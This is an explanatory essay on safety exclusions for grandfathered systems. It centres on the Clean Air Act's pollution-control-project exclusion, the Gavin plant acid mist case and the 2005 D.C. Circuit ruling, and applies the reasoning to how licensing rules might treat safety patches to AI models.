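# Exclusions for Safety-Improving Changes to Exempt Systems, from Power Plants to AI Models

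## Exempt systems and the changes that end an exemption

When a legislature tightens the rules for power plants, buildings or computer programs, it often exempts existing ones from some or all of the new rules. Lawyers call these exempt systems "grandfathered". The exemption usually ends when a certain kind or size of change, called the trigger, is made to the system, which must then meet the new rules in full. For example, the owner of an old factory who replaces the furnace may have to meet the standards for a new factory.

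Triggers can discourage changes that would make a system safer. An owner who knows of a fault may leave it alone, because repairing it could end the exemption. Some laws therefore contain a safety exclusion (or carve-out), under which a safety-improving change does not count as a trigger. Air pollution, aviation, medical and software law all have versions of it. People who draft rules for artificial intelligence must also decide whether to include one, since developers keep altering their models after release, often to reduce some harm.

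### Why laws exempt existing systems

The economic case for exemptions starts from the cost of changing something that already works. Shavell (2007), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, imagines a firm that fitted a smoke scrubber when it built its factory five years ago. A better and cheaper scrubber has since come on the market. Anyone building a factory today should obviously install the new one. The existing firm would have to buy it, take out the old one and perhaps rebuild around it, and all it would gain is the difference between the two devices. On this reasoning a regulator should leave the old system exempt when

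C + T > (p_old − p_new) × H

Here C is the price of the new precaution, and T is the transition cost, the extra expense of fitting it to an existing system. H is the harm an accident would do, and the two p's are the chances of an accident with the old precaution and with the new one. In one of Shavell's examples, a new device costs $22,000 and cuts the chance of a $900,000 accident from 7% to 4%. The benefit is $27,000, so the firm should switch. With $8,000 of transition costs, the total is $30,000, which exceeds the benefit, so the exemption is the better policy.

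The argument applies only to precautions that last, such as equipment, the layout of a building or the training of staff. It does not justify exempting anyone from a rule about how often to inspect a tank for leaks, because next year's inspections cost the same whatever the firm did this year. The argument also weakens over time, as old plants become more expensive to maintain and control technology improves. Zoning law follows roughly the same pattern. A house that stands 30 feet from the road can stay there when the town adopts a 50-foot rule, but the town may still make its owner connect to the sewer. Shavell notes that health and safety rules often contain no exemption.

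Other reasons for exemptions have less to do with efficiency. According to Hsu (2006), when Congress exempted existing facilities from new pollution controls in 1977, the argument was partly that a sudden change would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment. An article in Grist adds that existing firms gain when newcomers face higher costs, and that legislators can protect their constituents by placing most of the burden on factories not yet built. These political incentives may help explain why some exemptions outlast any economic case for them.

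The same inequality explains why some changes end an exemption. If a firm is going to shut its factory for renovation anyway, fitting a new safety device at the same time costs much less. If T falls from $8,000 to $1,000 in Shavell's example, the total cost is $23,000, below the $27,000 benefit, and the exemption should end. Regulators can rarely observe transition costs, so they use a visible proxy. Many zoning rules end the exemption when an alteration costs more than a set share of the structure's value, such as 50%. Under the US Clean Air Act, existing plants stay outside New Source Review, a permit process for major pollution sources, until a physical or operational change increases their emissions, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *State of New York, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2005).

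These stand-ins can end an exemption too early or preserve it too long. A factory can lose its exemption by building an expensive staff cafeteria, even though the cafeteria does nothing to make a cleaner furnace cheaper. It can also keep the exemption after a modest upgrade to the power plant, even if that was the ideal time to replace the furnace.

If no change ended the exemption, owners could renew an exempt plant piece by piece and never meet the new standard. Nash and Revesz (2007) point out in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* that an exemption already gives owners a reason to keep old plants running longer. Freedom to modernise those plants strengthens that reason. Huber (2019) warns that in extreme cases society can end up with more pollution than if the rules had never changed.

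### How a trigger can keep a known fault in place

In a hypothetical case, the owner of an exempt plant finds a fault that would cost $1 million to repair. Repairing it would save the owner $4 million in accidents and lost production. But the regulator might treat the repair as a change that ends the exemption and requires a review. The owner puts the chance of that at 20%, and expects the review and the new equipment it would require to cost $30 million.

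| Millions of dollars | No exclusion | With a safety exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the repair | +4 | +4 |
| Cost of the repair | −1 | −1 |
| Expected cost of review (20% × 30) | −6 | 0 |
| Net result for the owner | −3 | +3 |

Without an exclusion, the owner leaves the fault unrepaired, and would do so at any chance of review above 10%. Uncertainty about whether the repair triggers review does as much damage here as the rule itself, because the owner would make the repair without an exclusion if the regulator could promise in advance that it was not a trigger. Part of the $30 million would pay for the modern controls that the law requires of new plants, and the public might well want them. But the owner can avoid that bill by leaving the fault alone, so the public gets neither the controls nor the repair.

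Shavell's model predicts that some owners who would otherwise spend more on their property will hold their spending just below the level that ends the exemption. The evidence from real plants is weaker than the theoretical argument. In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram studied coal-fired power plants and found some evidence that the risk of New Source Review enforcement reduced capital spending, but no discernible effect on the plants' operation. Because capital spending includes much besides safety repairs, the study supports the general incentive but does not measure how many known faults owners left in place.

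A safety exclusion removes the $6 million expected cost of review, so the repair goes ahead. But it also gives owners a reason to label other changes as safety changes. Suppose the same owner wants a performance upgrade with a net profit of $5 million. This is the kind of change the trigger is meant to catch, so the chance of review is 90%. The expected cost of review is then $27 million, and the upgrade isn't worth making. If the owner can get the upgrade classed as a safety change, that cost disappears. The owner could even spend $1 million on a minor safety feature, combine it with the upgrade in one project (known as bundling), and still clear $4 million. The exclusion saves $6 million in expected cost on the genuine repair and $27 million on the upgrade, so owners have the strongest incentive to claim it for the changes that least qualify.

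An exclusion can also do harm more slowly, by discouraging replacement. An owner who was about to replace an old plant with one that meets current standards may repair it instead, now that repairs don't risk ending the exemption. Nash and Revesz raised a similar objection when the US government widened the range of changes that exempt plants could make from 2002. They accepted that the policy would encourage some desirable modernisation, but argued that it would discourage other modernisation.

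### Four questions for comparing rules

Because the incentive works in both directions, the legislature's wording of the exclusion matters a good deal. Laws differ on four questions.

If owners decide which changes count as safety changes, repairs happen quickly, but the owners also profit from the label. Requiring a regulator to approve each change in advance can guard against self-serving labels, but it delays repairs and requires staff who understand the technology. A regulator can also order a change, but only to fix faults it has heard about.

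A rule can judge a change by its purpose or by its effect. Officials can assess purpose before the work begins, using the plans and the owner's stated reason, but the owner can make that reason sound better than it is. Effects are harder to fake, but they may not show until later, and measuring them requires a baseline, an earlier state of the system to compare with the changed one. The choice of baseline can decide the outcome. Ten small changes may each look harmless when compared with the system a month earlier, yet together make it very different from the system that first received the exemption.

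A safety change can have collateral effects, meaning that it increases some harms while reducing the one it was aimed at. For example, equipment that removes one pollutant from smoke can produce more of another. A legislature can refuse the exclusion to any change with such an effect, tolerate small effects, or have someone weigh the gain against the loss. Weighing seems the most sensible option, though it requires a difficult judgement from whoever decides.

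An owner who promises that a change will reduce risk may be wrong, honestly or not. Unless someone measures the result afterwards, the regulator has only that promise to rely on. Good records also preserve the baseline for the next dispute.

### What developers change in an AI model

The AI models at issue are mostly large language models, which produce text and computer code and can increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. A model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers automatically. In pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and a computer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on much less material, that shapes the model for use,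 for example by rewarding helpful answers. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

Developers can also alter a product without changing the model's weights. A system prompt gives the model written instructions before it receives the user's message. An output filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks an answer and can block it before the user sees it. A safety patch may be any of these changes if it aims to reduce a specific harm. It may also be an interpretability-driven fix, in which researchers guide the change using measurements of what happens inside the model as well as its answers.

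The distinction matters for exemptions because some changes cost far more than others. A developer might have to discard a finished model and start over to satisfy a new rule about pretraining, while adding a filter or keeping a log of incidents costs little. On Shavell's reasoning, then, the developer of an existing model has a fair claim to exemption from a pretraining rule but a poor claim to exemption from a rule about filters or logs. Some changes also have wider side effects than others. A filter leaves the model unchanged, while fine-tuning adjusts weights that serve many tasks and can alter answers on unrelated subjects.

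Developers update deployed models far more often than anyone modifies a boiler or an airframe. Changing a boiler means shutting it down, and an airline has to take its aircraft out of service one at a time. A developer who runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, and changing the system prompt may take minutes. Models also need updates more, because users can type anything, so many faults come to light only after release, and people who find ways around the safeguards share them. But when a model's weights are downloadable, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

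Because developers patch models so often, even a small chance of review per patch can discourage them from releasing fixes promptly. Suppose each safety patch carries a 2% chance of triggering the $30 million review. The expected cost is $600,000 per patch, more than many small patches would be worth to the developer. A developer who released one every week would face about a 65% chance of at least one review within the year (1 − 0.98^52). The developer would therefore have reason to save up fixes for one large release, leaving known faults open in the meantime. An exclusion for every safety patch would remove that incentive, but fifty patches a year can also add up to a substantially different model, so the choice of baseline is more pressing than it is for a boiler.

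### Whether any country licenses the training of AI models

As of early December 2026, no country appears to require a licence to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing or releasing new models. An analysis in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system without statutory authority.

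The government has limited the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither company needed permission to train them. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and a broad launch was approved in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a sharply critical account of these events from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A later Lawfare article by the same author, Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI …*, points out that the government has not published the framework, so even the list of models it covers is uncertain.

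Other American measures do not require permits. Six companies have made a pledge, still voluntary, to hire external auditors by December 31, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

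On December 6, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new frontier AI law and said that testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He worried that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act exempts some existing systems. It places duties on model providers but does not require a licence to train models. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public and exclude in-house research and development.

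A licensing bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would make laboratories obtain permission from a new federal department before working on "advanced" AI. The department could move the threshold for "advanced" as the technology improves. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, doubted whether more moderate Democrats would support the bill. Senate negotiators have also worked on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Outside the EU, then, safety exclusions for AI models are largely a question about laws that nobody has passed. Legislators would have to decide how a licensing law treats models that developers have already trained, and the same question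 would arise each time the department moved the threshold.

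## The Clean Air Act exclusion for pollution control projects

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the Clean Air Act, first wrote a safety exclusion into its rules in 1975 and produced its most detailed version in 2002. The exclusion covered pollution control projects (PCPs), changes to a plant meant to cut its emissions. New Source Review (NSR) applies to an existing plant only when a change increases its emissions. A PCP can still need an exclusion because a device that removes one pollutant can create another, and the Act counts each pollutant separately.

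### The trigger in New Source Review

In 1970, Congress defined "modification" as any physical change to a plant, or change in how it operates, that increases the amount of any air pollutant the plant emits or adds a pollutant it did not emit before. An official therefore asks first whether a change will occur and then whether emissions will rise. The definition does not provide for offsetting a small increase in one pollutant with a large cut in another.

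EPA (1992) acknowledged in a rule for electric utilities that the definition, taken literally, could cover the repair of a single leaky pipe. EPA has narrowed it at both steps. It does not treat routine maintenance, longer operating hours or higher production as changes by themselves. It also counts an increase in emissions only if it is "significant", a threshold that varies by pollutant and is 7 tons a year for sulfuric acid mist. Owners can sometimes stay below the threshold by subtracting other recent cuts in the same pollutant at the same plant, which is called netting.

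The result also depends on the unit of measurement. Congress used one definition for two programmes, but EPA measures emissions differently for each. For the performance standards, which date from 1970 and limit emissions from new equipment, EPA compares hourly emissions at full capacity. For NSR, which Congress added in 1977, it compares annual totals. Suppose an old boiler emits 100 kilograms of a pollutant an hour but breaks down so often that it runs only 4,000 hours a year. After the owner replaces the worn parts, it runs for 6,000 hours. Its hourly rate is still 100 kilograms, but its annual emissions have risen from 400 to 600 metric tons. The owner may have to go through NSR even though the performance standards still don't apply.

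Owners have to work out the annual figures before they build anything, so whether a project needs review depends on a prediction. Before 2002, EPA normally used the average of the previous two years as the baseline. Outside the electricity industry, if EPA considered that a changed unit had not yet "begun normal operations", it assumed that the unit would run at full capacity all year. A project that reduced emissions could therefore be counted as increasing them. For example, a unit might emit 300 tons a year while running half the time. If a project cut its emission rate by 30%, it would emit 210 tons at its usual hours but 420 tons if it ran all year, so the project would be counted as a 120-ton increase. The owner could avoid review by accepting an enforceable cap on emissions, but this would limit how much the unit could run.

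An owner who triggered NSR needed a permit before starting construction. Where the air already met national standards, the owner had to install the "best available control technology", which regulators choose case by case with cost in mind, and show that the extra pollution would not exceed the area's limits. Where the air did not meet the standards, the owner had to achieve the stricter "lowest achievable emission rate" and offset the increase with cuts at other plants. As the D.C. Circuit noted, the owner also had to show that the company's other plants complied with the Act.

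In areas with clean air, these duties apply only to the pollutants that increase significantly. An owner who installs a control for nitrogen oxides that also produces acid mist would face review for the mist. Removing the mist can still be expensive, since a wet electrostatic precipitator, which uses an electric charge to pull it out of the exhaust gas, costs $50 million to $200 million, according to Thurlow's article in *Ecology Law Quarterly*.

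### How the exclusion grew

| Year | Plants covered | Who decided | What the project had to do | Limits on collateral increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Those subject to performance standards | Owner, at first | Have pollution reduction as its primary function | None for newly added controls |
| 1992 | Electric utilities under NSR | Owner, at first | Aim to cut emissions without making the unit worse for the environment overall | No breach of air-quality limits |
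| 1994 | Other industries under NSR | Permitting authority, before construction | Have pollution reduction as its primary function and bring a net benefit | As in 1992, plus minimisation, and offsets in polluted areas |
| 2002 | All industries under NSR | Owner for listed technologies, authority for the rest | Bring a net benefit to air quality | Much as in 1994 |

The 1975 exclusion, a single sentence, covered "any system or device whose primary function is the reduction of air pollutants". An owner lost it only by removing a control system or replacing it with one that EPA judged worse for the environment. The exclusion applied to a newly added device regardless of what else the device might emit.

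When Congress created NSR two years later, it borrowed the definition of modification from the performance standards. EPA later argued that Congress had meant to carry over the exclusion as well, and excused individual projects from review on that basis. It was uneasy about using the 1975 wording unchanged because NSR, unlike the performance standards, is partly about the quality of the surrounding air. EPA kept adding to the exclusion for three decades before the D.C. Circuit held in 2005 that the Act permitted no such exclusion from NSR.

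The 1992 version was a response to acid rain. In 1990 Congress had ordered electric utilities to cut sulfur dioxide by about 10 million tons a year in two phases, starting with 111 named plants in 1995. Hundreds of boilers would soon need scrubbers, new burners or cleaner coal. Also in 1990, a federal appeals court had ruled on a Wisconsin utility's plan to renovate boilers that were 35 to 50 years old, and the decision left the industry unsure how EPA would measure an increase in emissions. One commenter warned that if every fuel switch and scrubber needed a permit, the applications would overwhelm EPA and delay the acid rain programme.

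EPA therefore excluded pollution controls and switches to cleaner fuel at existing utility units. A utility that switched to low-sulfur coal could also alter its boiler to keep the switch from reducing capacity. It could not use the exclusion to restore capacity already lost or to make the plant more efficient. Some companies asked EPA to extend the exclusion to non-routine repairs done alongside a control project, a form of bundling, but EPA refused.

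Opponents pointed out that equipment for removing sulfur dioxide could increase nitrogen oxides and particulates, and that burners designed to produce less nitrogen oxide could release more organic compounds. EPA replied that these increases would be small compared with the reductions, and that officials could demand computer modelling if they suspected a breach of air-quality limits. But the rule did not explicitly require utilities to tell officials about their projects. EPA expected officials to find out anyway, through state permits or filings with utility commissions. That was a reasonable guess for utilities, which were closely regulated and had similar equipment at most of their plants, but it would have been much riskier for chemical works or paper mills.

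EPA was more cautious with those industries. In 1994 John Seitz, who ran its office for air quality planning, sent a memorandum to the regional offices. *Pollution Control Projects and New Source Review (NSR) Applicability* (Seitz 1994) set interim conditions under which state and local authorities could exclude projects one at a time. Owners had to get approval before construction, and the public normally had a chance to comment. If a project significantly increased a pollutant that already exceeded the national standard in that area, the owner or the state had to find an equal reduction elsewhere.

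The guidance also extended the exclusion to "pollution prevention", such as replacing a solvent-based paint with a water-based one. This made it harder to tell a safety change from an ordinary upgrade. Seitz noted that nearly every modernisation that saves fuel or materials also lowers emissions per unit of output. Such modernisation also makes the plant cheaper to run, so the owner may run it more and emit more in total. He therefore told authorities to refuse the exclusion to any pollution prevention project likely to increase use of the unit. Authorities were also supposed to be able to monitor use afterwards and reconsider the exclusion if use rose.

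Three of his examples show where EPA drew the line:

- A chemical plant installs an oxidiser, a device that burns off organic vapours. It removes 3,000 tons of them a year and creates 200 tons of nitrogen oxides. The project can qualify if the owner has kept the nitrogen oxides as low as practicable and they do not breach air-quality limits. Where nitrogen oxides are subject to the stricter rules for polluted areas, the owner also needs 200 tons of offsets.
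- A company replaces a coal boiler with a gas turbine that supplies the same energy and emits less of every pollutant per hour. This does not qualify, because the turbine is a new unit.
- A manufacturer rebuilds a production line to make more goods at lower cost, and emissions per item fall. This does not qualify either, because the environmental gain is incidental.

Only the oxidiser can qualify for the exclusion, even though it creates a new pollution problem and the turbine is in every respect cleaner than the boiler it replaces. EPA reasoned that Congress had meant major investments in new equipment to face review, and that an exclusion for every cleaner replacement would have covered much of the ordinary renewal of old plants. The company could still avoid review by netting, which would count the reduction from removing the boiler against the turbine's emissions.

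### The 2002 rule, step by step

EPA had planned to replace the interim guidance by early 1996, but the final version came almost seven years later. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2002) combined the utility rule and the 1994 guidance into one exclusion for all industries.

**Eligibility.** The project had to reduce emissions of some air pollutant from an existing unit. Changes that increased a unit's capacity did not qualify. An owner could replace an old control device with a more effective one, or with an equally effective one that used less energy. Changes in working practices could also qualify.

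EPA dropped its 1996 proposal to require that a project's primary purpose be cutting pollution. Industry and a state trade association had objected that many projects serve several purposes, and that officials would waste time investigating motives. EPA agreed that it should not concern itself with "a source's motivation". It also let projects qualify even if the owner would use the unit more afterwards, reversing part of the 1994 guidance. A cleaner process that was also more profitable could now qualify if the owner's forecast showed a net environmental benefit, which made the exclusion more dependent on that forecast.

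**Listed technologies.** EPA published a list of controls that it presumed to be beneficial. The list included scrubbers for sulfur dioxide, filters and electrostatic precipitators for particulates, low-emission burners and catalytic systems for nitrogen oxides, and incinerators for organic vapours. It also included some fuel switches, such as from coal to natural gas. To add to the list, EPA had to show in a public rulemaking that the technology worked in practice and did more good than harm. Officials could overturn the presumption for a particular plant, for example if the owner would not run the device properly.

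A listed technology did not have to be the best available. EPA acknowledged that low-emission burners on large turbines would rarely satisfy a full review, but listed them because they were better than no control. The listing allowed an owner who might otherwise do nothing to make a moderate improvement without paying for an excellent one.

**The "environmentally beneficial" test.** For an unlisted project, the authority compared the unit's expected emissions with its baseline and judged whether the benefit of the reduction outweighed the harm of any collateral increase. In one of EPA's examples the sum is easy. A factory emits 200 tons a year of a solvent that damages the ozone layer, with an ozone-depleting potential of 1.0. It switches to a substitute with a potential of 0.02 but emits 400 tons of it:

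before: 200 × 1.0 = 200

after: 400 × 0.02 = 8

Emissions have doubled by weight, but the potential damage to the ozone layer has fallen by 96%. Most choices have no common scale like this. Nitrogen oxides contribute to smog over a wide region, while acid mist may irritate the lungs of people who live beside the plant, and you can't tell which matters more by comparing tons. Because different pollutants are hard to compare, EPA declined to require that new technologies be as effective as listed ones. It also asked the public how to weigh effects on water and land, received no suggestions, and excluded those effects from the test. In 1994, by contrast, Seitz had told officials assessing one project to check that it caused no harm outside the air.

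Owners also had to keep collateral emissions as low as the chosen device normally allows, but they did not have to add a second device to control them. Under the approach Seitz had described, an official could set combustion conditions for a new burner to limit carbon monoxide, but would not ask the owner to consider a catalyst to remove it.

**Air-quality safeguards.** Even a project with a large net benefit lost the exclusion if it would cause or contribute to a breach of a national air-quality standard, push pollution in an area past the permitted increase, or harm visibility and similar values in certain national parks. In areas that already failed a standard, the owner or the authority had to offset any significant increase in the pollutant it covers. EPA expected most projects to need no modelling, because any pollution increases they caused as a side effect would be small.

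If a reduction, such as a cut in organic vapours, had qualified a project for the exclusion, the owner couldn't also use it as a credit to cancel an increase elsewhere. EPA reasoned that the owner had already used the reduction to justify the collateral increase and the exemption from review.

**Notice.** For a listed technology, the owner sent the authority a notice with a description of the project, a forecast of the increases and decreases in emissions, and a demonstration that air quality would not suffer. The owner could then begin construction immediately. The authority could still object and stop the project later, when the owner might already have spent a lot of money. For an unlisted technology, the owner had to wait for the authority's approval, which required a 30-day public comment period and an opportunity for a hearing. Separate state permit rules for smaller changes still applied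 in both cases.

**Records and later checks.** The owner had a continuing duty to operate the project in line with the analysis in the notice, and failing to follow the exclusion's terms could bring the plant into NSR. The notice therefore served as a record of both the baseline and the owner's promise. But for changes outside the exclusion, EPA did not require owners to keep records of the resulting emissions if they saw no reasonable possibility that the change counted as a modification. The D.C. Circuit later found that EPA had not explained how it could enforce NSR without those records.

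### Acid mist at the Gavin plant

The General James M. Gavin power plant is a 2,600-megawatt coal plant beside the village of Cheshire, Ohio, which had about 200 residents in 2001. In May of that year, the plant's owner, American Electric Power (AEP), started running a system to cut its nitrogen oxide emissions. ENR's *Equipment added to clean emissions produces acid plume* put the cost at $200 million. AEP said in a 2002 statement that it had finished the work early to earn credits towards new federal limits.

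The technology, selective catalytic reduction, passes exhaust gas over a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water vapour. At Gavin the catalyst also converted some sulfur dioxide into sulfur trioxide. The sulfur trioxide combined with water vapour to form sulfuric acid, which left the stack as a fine mist. The plant burned high-sulfur coal, which made the problem worse. A blue plume appeared in June, and on hot, humid days it sank to the ground.

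Emissions of acid mist had been between 9,000 and 11,000 pounds a day. According to Thurlow, they allegedly rose to more than 64,000. Even from the top of the earlier range, this is an increase of 53,000 pounds, or 26.5 tons, a day. The plant would have passed the review threshold of 7 tons a year in less than seven hours. Just 150 days at the higher rate would have added about 4,000 tons, more than 500 times the threshold.

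Residents reported asthma-like symptoms and found paint corroding on their cars and houses. Federal toxicologists studied the sulfur dioxide and acid mist in the village and concluded that the emissions were a public health hazard for some residents. The highest official measurement of acid mist was about 120 micrograms per cubic metre. Thurlow cites studies in which the mist affected children with asthma at 70 micrograms and the lungs of healthy adults at 100. AEP maintained that measured air quality had never exceeded any health-based standard. That claim and the toxicologists' conclusion can both be true, because some people may fall ill at concentrations that no standard forbids. In 2002 AEP said it would spend about $7 million on injection systems to prevent sulfur trioxide from forming at one of the plant's two units. It also paid $20 million to buy most of the village.

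Gavin is a hard case for any exclusion that depends on weighing benefits against harms. The reduction in nitrogen oxides helped people across a wide region, each of them probably a little, while the acid mist fell on one village. An official who weighed the two might well have approved the project, leaving the people of Cheshire no better off. A requirement to minimise the collateral effect would have helped them more, since the fix AEP announced for one unit cost a small fraction of what the catalytic system did. But that requirement would have worked only if someone had foreseen the mist. The increase came as a surprise, and a full review before construction might have missed it too, because it would have relied on much the same engineering forecasts. A duty to take measurements after the system started up, and to act on them, would have protected the village more reliably.

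At the end of 2002, about a year and a half after the blue plume appeared, EPA added selective catalytic reduction to its list of controls presumed to be beneficial. The owner of a similar plant could then send in a notice and start building the same day. The owner still had to forecast the acid mist, and an official who knew about Gavin could have challenged the presumption. The air-quality safeguard was less useful here, because it let officials demand an analysis when they expected a significant increase in a pollutant with its own national air-quality standard. Sulfuric acid mist has no such standard, although it contributes to fine particles, which do. Listing the technology was sensible as a general judgement, but the harm at Gavin came from using it with a particular coal in a particular place.

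### Whether review deterred cleaner plants

EPA justified the 2002 exclusion by saying that it removed a disincentive that "might otherwise prevent" companies from controlling pollution. This is plausible. The chemical plant in Seitz's example was not required to install its oxidiser when it proposed to do so, and without an exclusion, its 200 tons of nitrogen oxides could have led to a long review. The owner could have avoided that review by leaving the organic vapours uncontrolled.

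It is much less clear how often this happened. EPA said that the exclusion would help only a subset of projects, partly because most pollution controls, such as filters that catch soot, do not increase any of the main pollutants and so never trigger NSR. The problem is largely confined to devices that substantially increase another pollutant, such as incinerators and some burners and catalysts, and to projects that lead owners to use a plant more. These projects can be large, but they are a small part of what companies do to reduce pollution.

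Many of the remaining projects were compulsory. Unlike the owner in the first section's example, a utility facing the acid rain deadlines could not choose to do nothing. The risk of review might have delayed its scrubber or led it to comply another way, perhaps by buying emission allowances from another company. EPA's stated concern in 1992 was that NSR should not bias utilities towards or against any way of complying. Avoiding that bias is a good reason for an exclusion, but it is different from the claim that owners would otherwise have left their plants dirty.

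In May 2001 President Bush's energy policy group recommended a review of how NSR affected investment in power plants and refineries, energy efficiency and environmental protection. EPA met more than 100 groups, held four public meetings and received over 130,000 written comments before it reported in June 2002. Consultation on that scale can show which rules owners find burdensome, but it is a poor way to count the projects they would have carried out under different rules, because companies that want a rule relaxed have an incentive to describe it as an obstacle. When EPA changed the method for calculating emissions in 2020, it again argued that owners might forgo beneficial projects because of the burden of review, as the National Law Review reported.

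Bushnell and Wolfram's study of coal plants, discussed in the first section, offers better evidence because it examined what owners did, but it does not isolate spending on pollution controls. Utilities had their own exclusion for control projects from 1992 on, so if the risk of enforcement reduced their capital spending after that, the cuts were probably mostly to projects the exclusion did not cover, including some that would have extended the lives of old plants. Whether the public lost anything from those cancellations depends on what the owners would have built.

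The exclusion's effect is hard to measure by comparing utilities, which gained a formal exclusion in 1992, with industries that had to seek approval case by case, because the acid rain programme forced utilities to install controls during the same years. A more convincing test would compare control projects within one industry, some expected to push emissions of a second pollutant just above the threshold for review and others expected to leave them just below it. If owners abandoned or postponed the first group noticeably more often, the review requirement would be the likely reason, and the difference would give a rough estimate of how many improvements an exclusion could save.

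## The 2005 court ruling and attempts to restore the exclusion

In June 2005, the D.C. Circuit struck down the exclusion for pollution control projects that EPA had published two and a half years earlier, holding that the Clean Air Act gave EPA no authority to create it. New York, other states and environmental groups had sued because they thought the 2002 rules let too many changes escape review, while industry groups had sued because they thought the rules required review of too many. The court did not rule on whether such an exclusion is a good idea, so Congress remained free to enact one.

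### Why EPA lacked the authority

EPA conceded that installing a control device is literally a change under the Act. The agency therefore had to show that Congress intended a narrower meaning.

EPA relied mainly on history, arguing that when Congress borrowed the definition of modification from the performance standards, it also adopted the standards' 1975 exclusion for pollution control. The judges found no sign that Congress had meant to adopt existing regulations as well as the words of the statute. EPA's regulations were also inconsistent, since the 1975 performance standards listed pollution control as an exception but the 1974 rules for areas with clean air, the forerunner of part of New Source Review, did not.

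Environmental groups also cited history, noting that in 1970 Congress had rejected a draft definition that excluded "pollution abatement facilities". In 1990 Congress wrote explicit exemptions for clean coal technology and for control projects in the most polluted areas, which suggested that it created exemptions explicitly when it wanted them. The judges were wary of using a 1990 law to interpret one from 1977. But they concluded that EPA could not create an exemption by regulation unless Congress had clearly given it that power, and EPA could not identify a provision that did.

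EPA also argued that it would be "absurd" for Congress to discourage pollution controls by requiring review of them. The court saw nothing inherently absurd in raising the regulatory cost of a project that reduces one pollutant but increases another. It said Congress could reasonably have thought that trade-offs between pollutants are hard to measure, and therefore required review of any significant increase in any of them. EPA itself had found pollutants hard to compare when it wrote the 2002 rule.

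In another part of the opinion, the judges noted that broad review secures better controls on the changes that go through it, but may also deter owners from making changes and so keep older, dirtier equipment running. They wrote that they were "in no position to say which effects predominate". In a separate opinion, Judge Williams traced the problem to the decision to set stricter standards for new plants than for old ones. He contrasted such standards with a charge on emissions or a market in pollution permits. Under either of these, owners would have no exemption to lose. If every ton of a pollutant cost $500, the owner of a plant of any age would install a device that removed it for $300 a ton.

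### Clean units, plantwide caps and missing records

The same ruling dealt with three other parts of the 2002 rules, including the "Clean Unit" test. A unit with state-of-the-art controls could keep Clean Unit status for ten years, and during that time a change that left the status intact did not count as an increase, even if the unit emitted more. For example, if a unit had a permit for 500 tons a year, a change that raised its actual emissions from 300 tons to 450 would not count as an increase, because the unit would still be within its limit. The judges struck the test down because Congress had referred to the amount "emitted", which they took to mean actual emissions, and had used different terms elsewhere in the Act for potential emissions and for emission limits.

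The court upheld an alternative called a plantwide applicability limitation, which caps a plant's total emissions of one pollutant. EPA sets the cap by taking the plant's actual emissions over two years, which the owner can choose from the previous ten, and adding a margin equal to the threshold for a significant increase. The cap lasts ten years and can be renewed. While total emissions stay below it, no change at the plant triggers New Source Review for that pollutant.

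For example, if a plant's baseline for sulfuric acid mist is 100 tons a year, adding the 7-ton threshold gives a cap of 107. The owner can install a catalytic system that adds 20 tons of mist if another measure, such as burning cleaner coal in a second boiler, removes 14. Nobody has to decide whether the catalytic system is a pollution control project or whether its benefits outweigh the mist. The owner could also use the room under the cap to expand production. Because safety changes and commercial changes are subject to the same limit, the owner gains nothing by presenting one as the other or by bundling them.

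A cap works only if someone measures total emissions. An owner with a cap must use a monitoring system that EPA has approved, have it revalidated every five years, and keep a running 12-month total for each unit. The owner must also report twice a year, and promptly after any deviation. If the Gavin plant in Ohio had operated under a cap on acid mist set near its earlier emissions, the reported increase of 26.5 tons a day would have exceeded the cap within the first month. A cap on nitrogen oxides alone would not have protected the plant's neighbours, because it would not have covered the mist.

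EPA had some evidence that caps also encourage reductions. In six pilot projects, plants with similar flexible permits cut their emissions to between 27% and 83% below their caps, apparently to leave room for later expansion. EPA more cautiously predicted reductions of 10% to 33% from the new rule. Environmental groups objected that the pilots had used shorter permits and more recent baselines. Under the new rule, an owner could base the cap on the two dirtiest years of the past ten, which might set it so high that it required no reduction. The judges deferred to EPA, which expected the ten-year window to affect only a small share of plants. The objection is still a good one for any plant whose emissions have fallen a lot, because its owner could let them rise again without review.

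The court was less tolerant of the record-keeping exemption for owners who saw no "reasonable possibility" of a significant increase in pollution, and it told EPA to justify the exemption or replace it. Before 2002, utilities had to submit at least five years of data so that officials could check their forecasts. EPA's lawyers argued that officials could always inspect a plant and ask for information, but the judges answered that "even inherent authority depends on evidence." For example, an owner could understate the pollution expected during breakdowns, conclude that review was unnecessary, and leave officials no way to check. Williams added that EPA had to weigh the burden of each record against its value for enforcement, though it did not have to achieve perfect compliance, which often costs too much.

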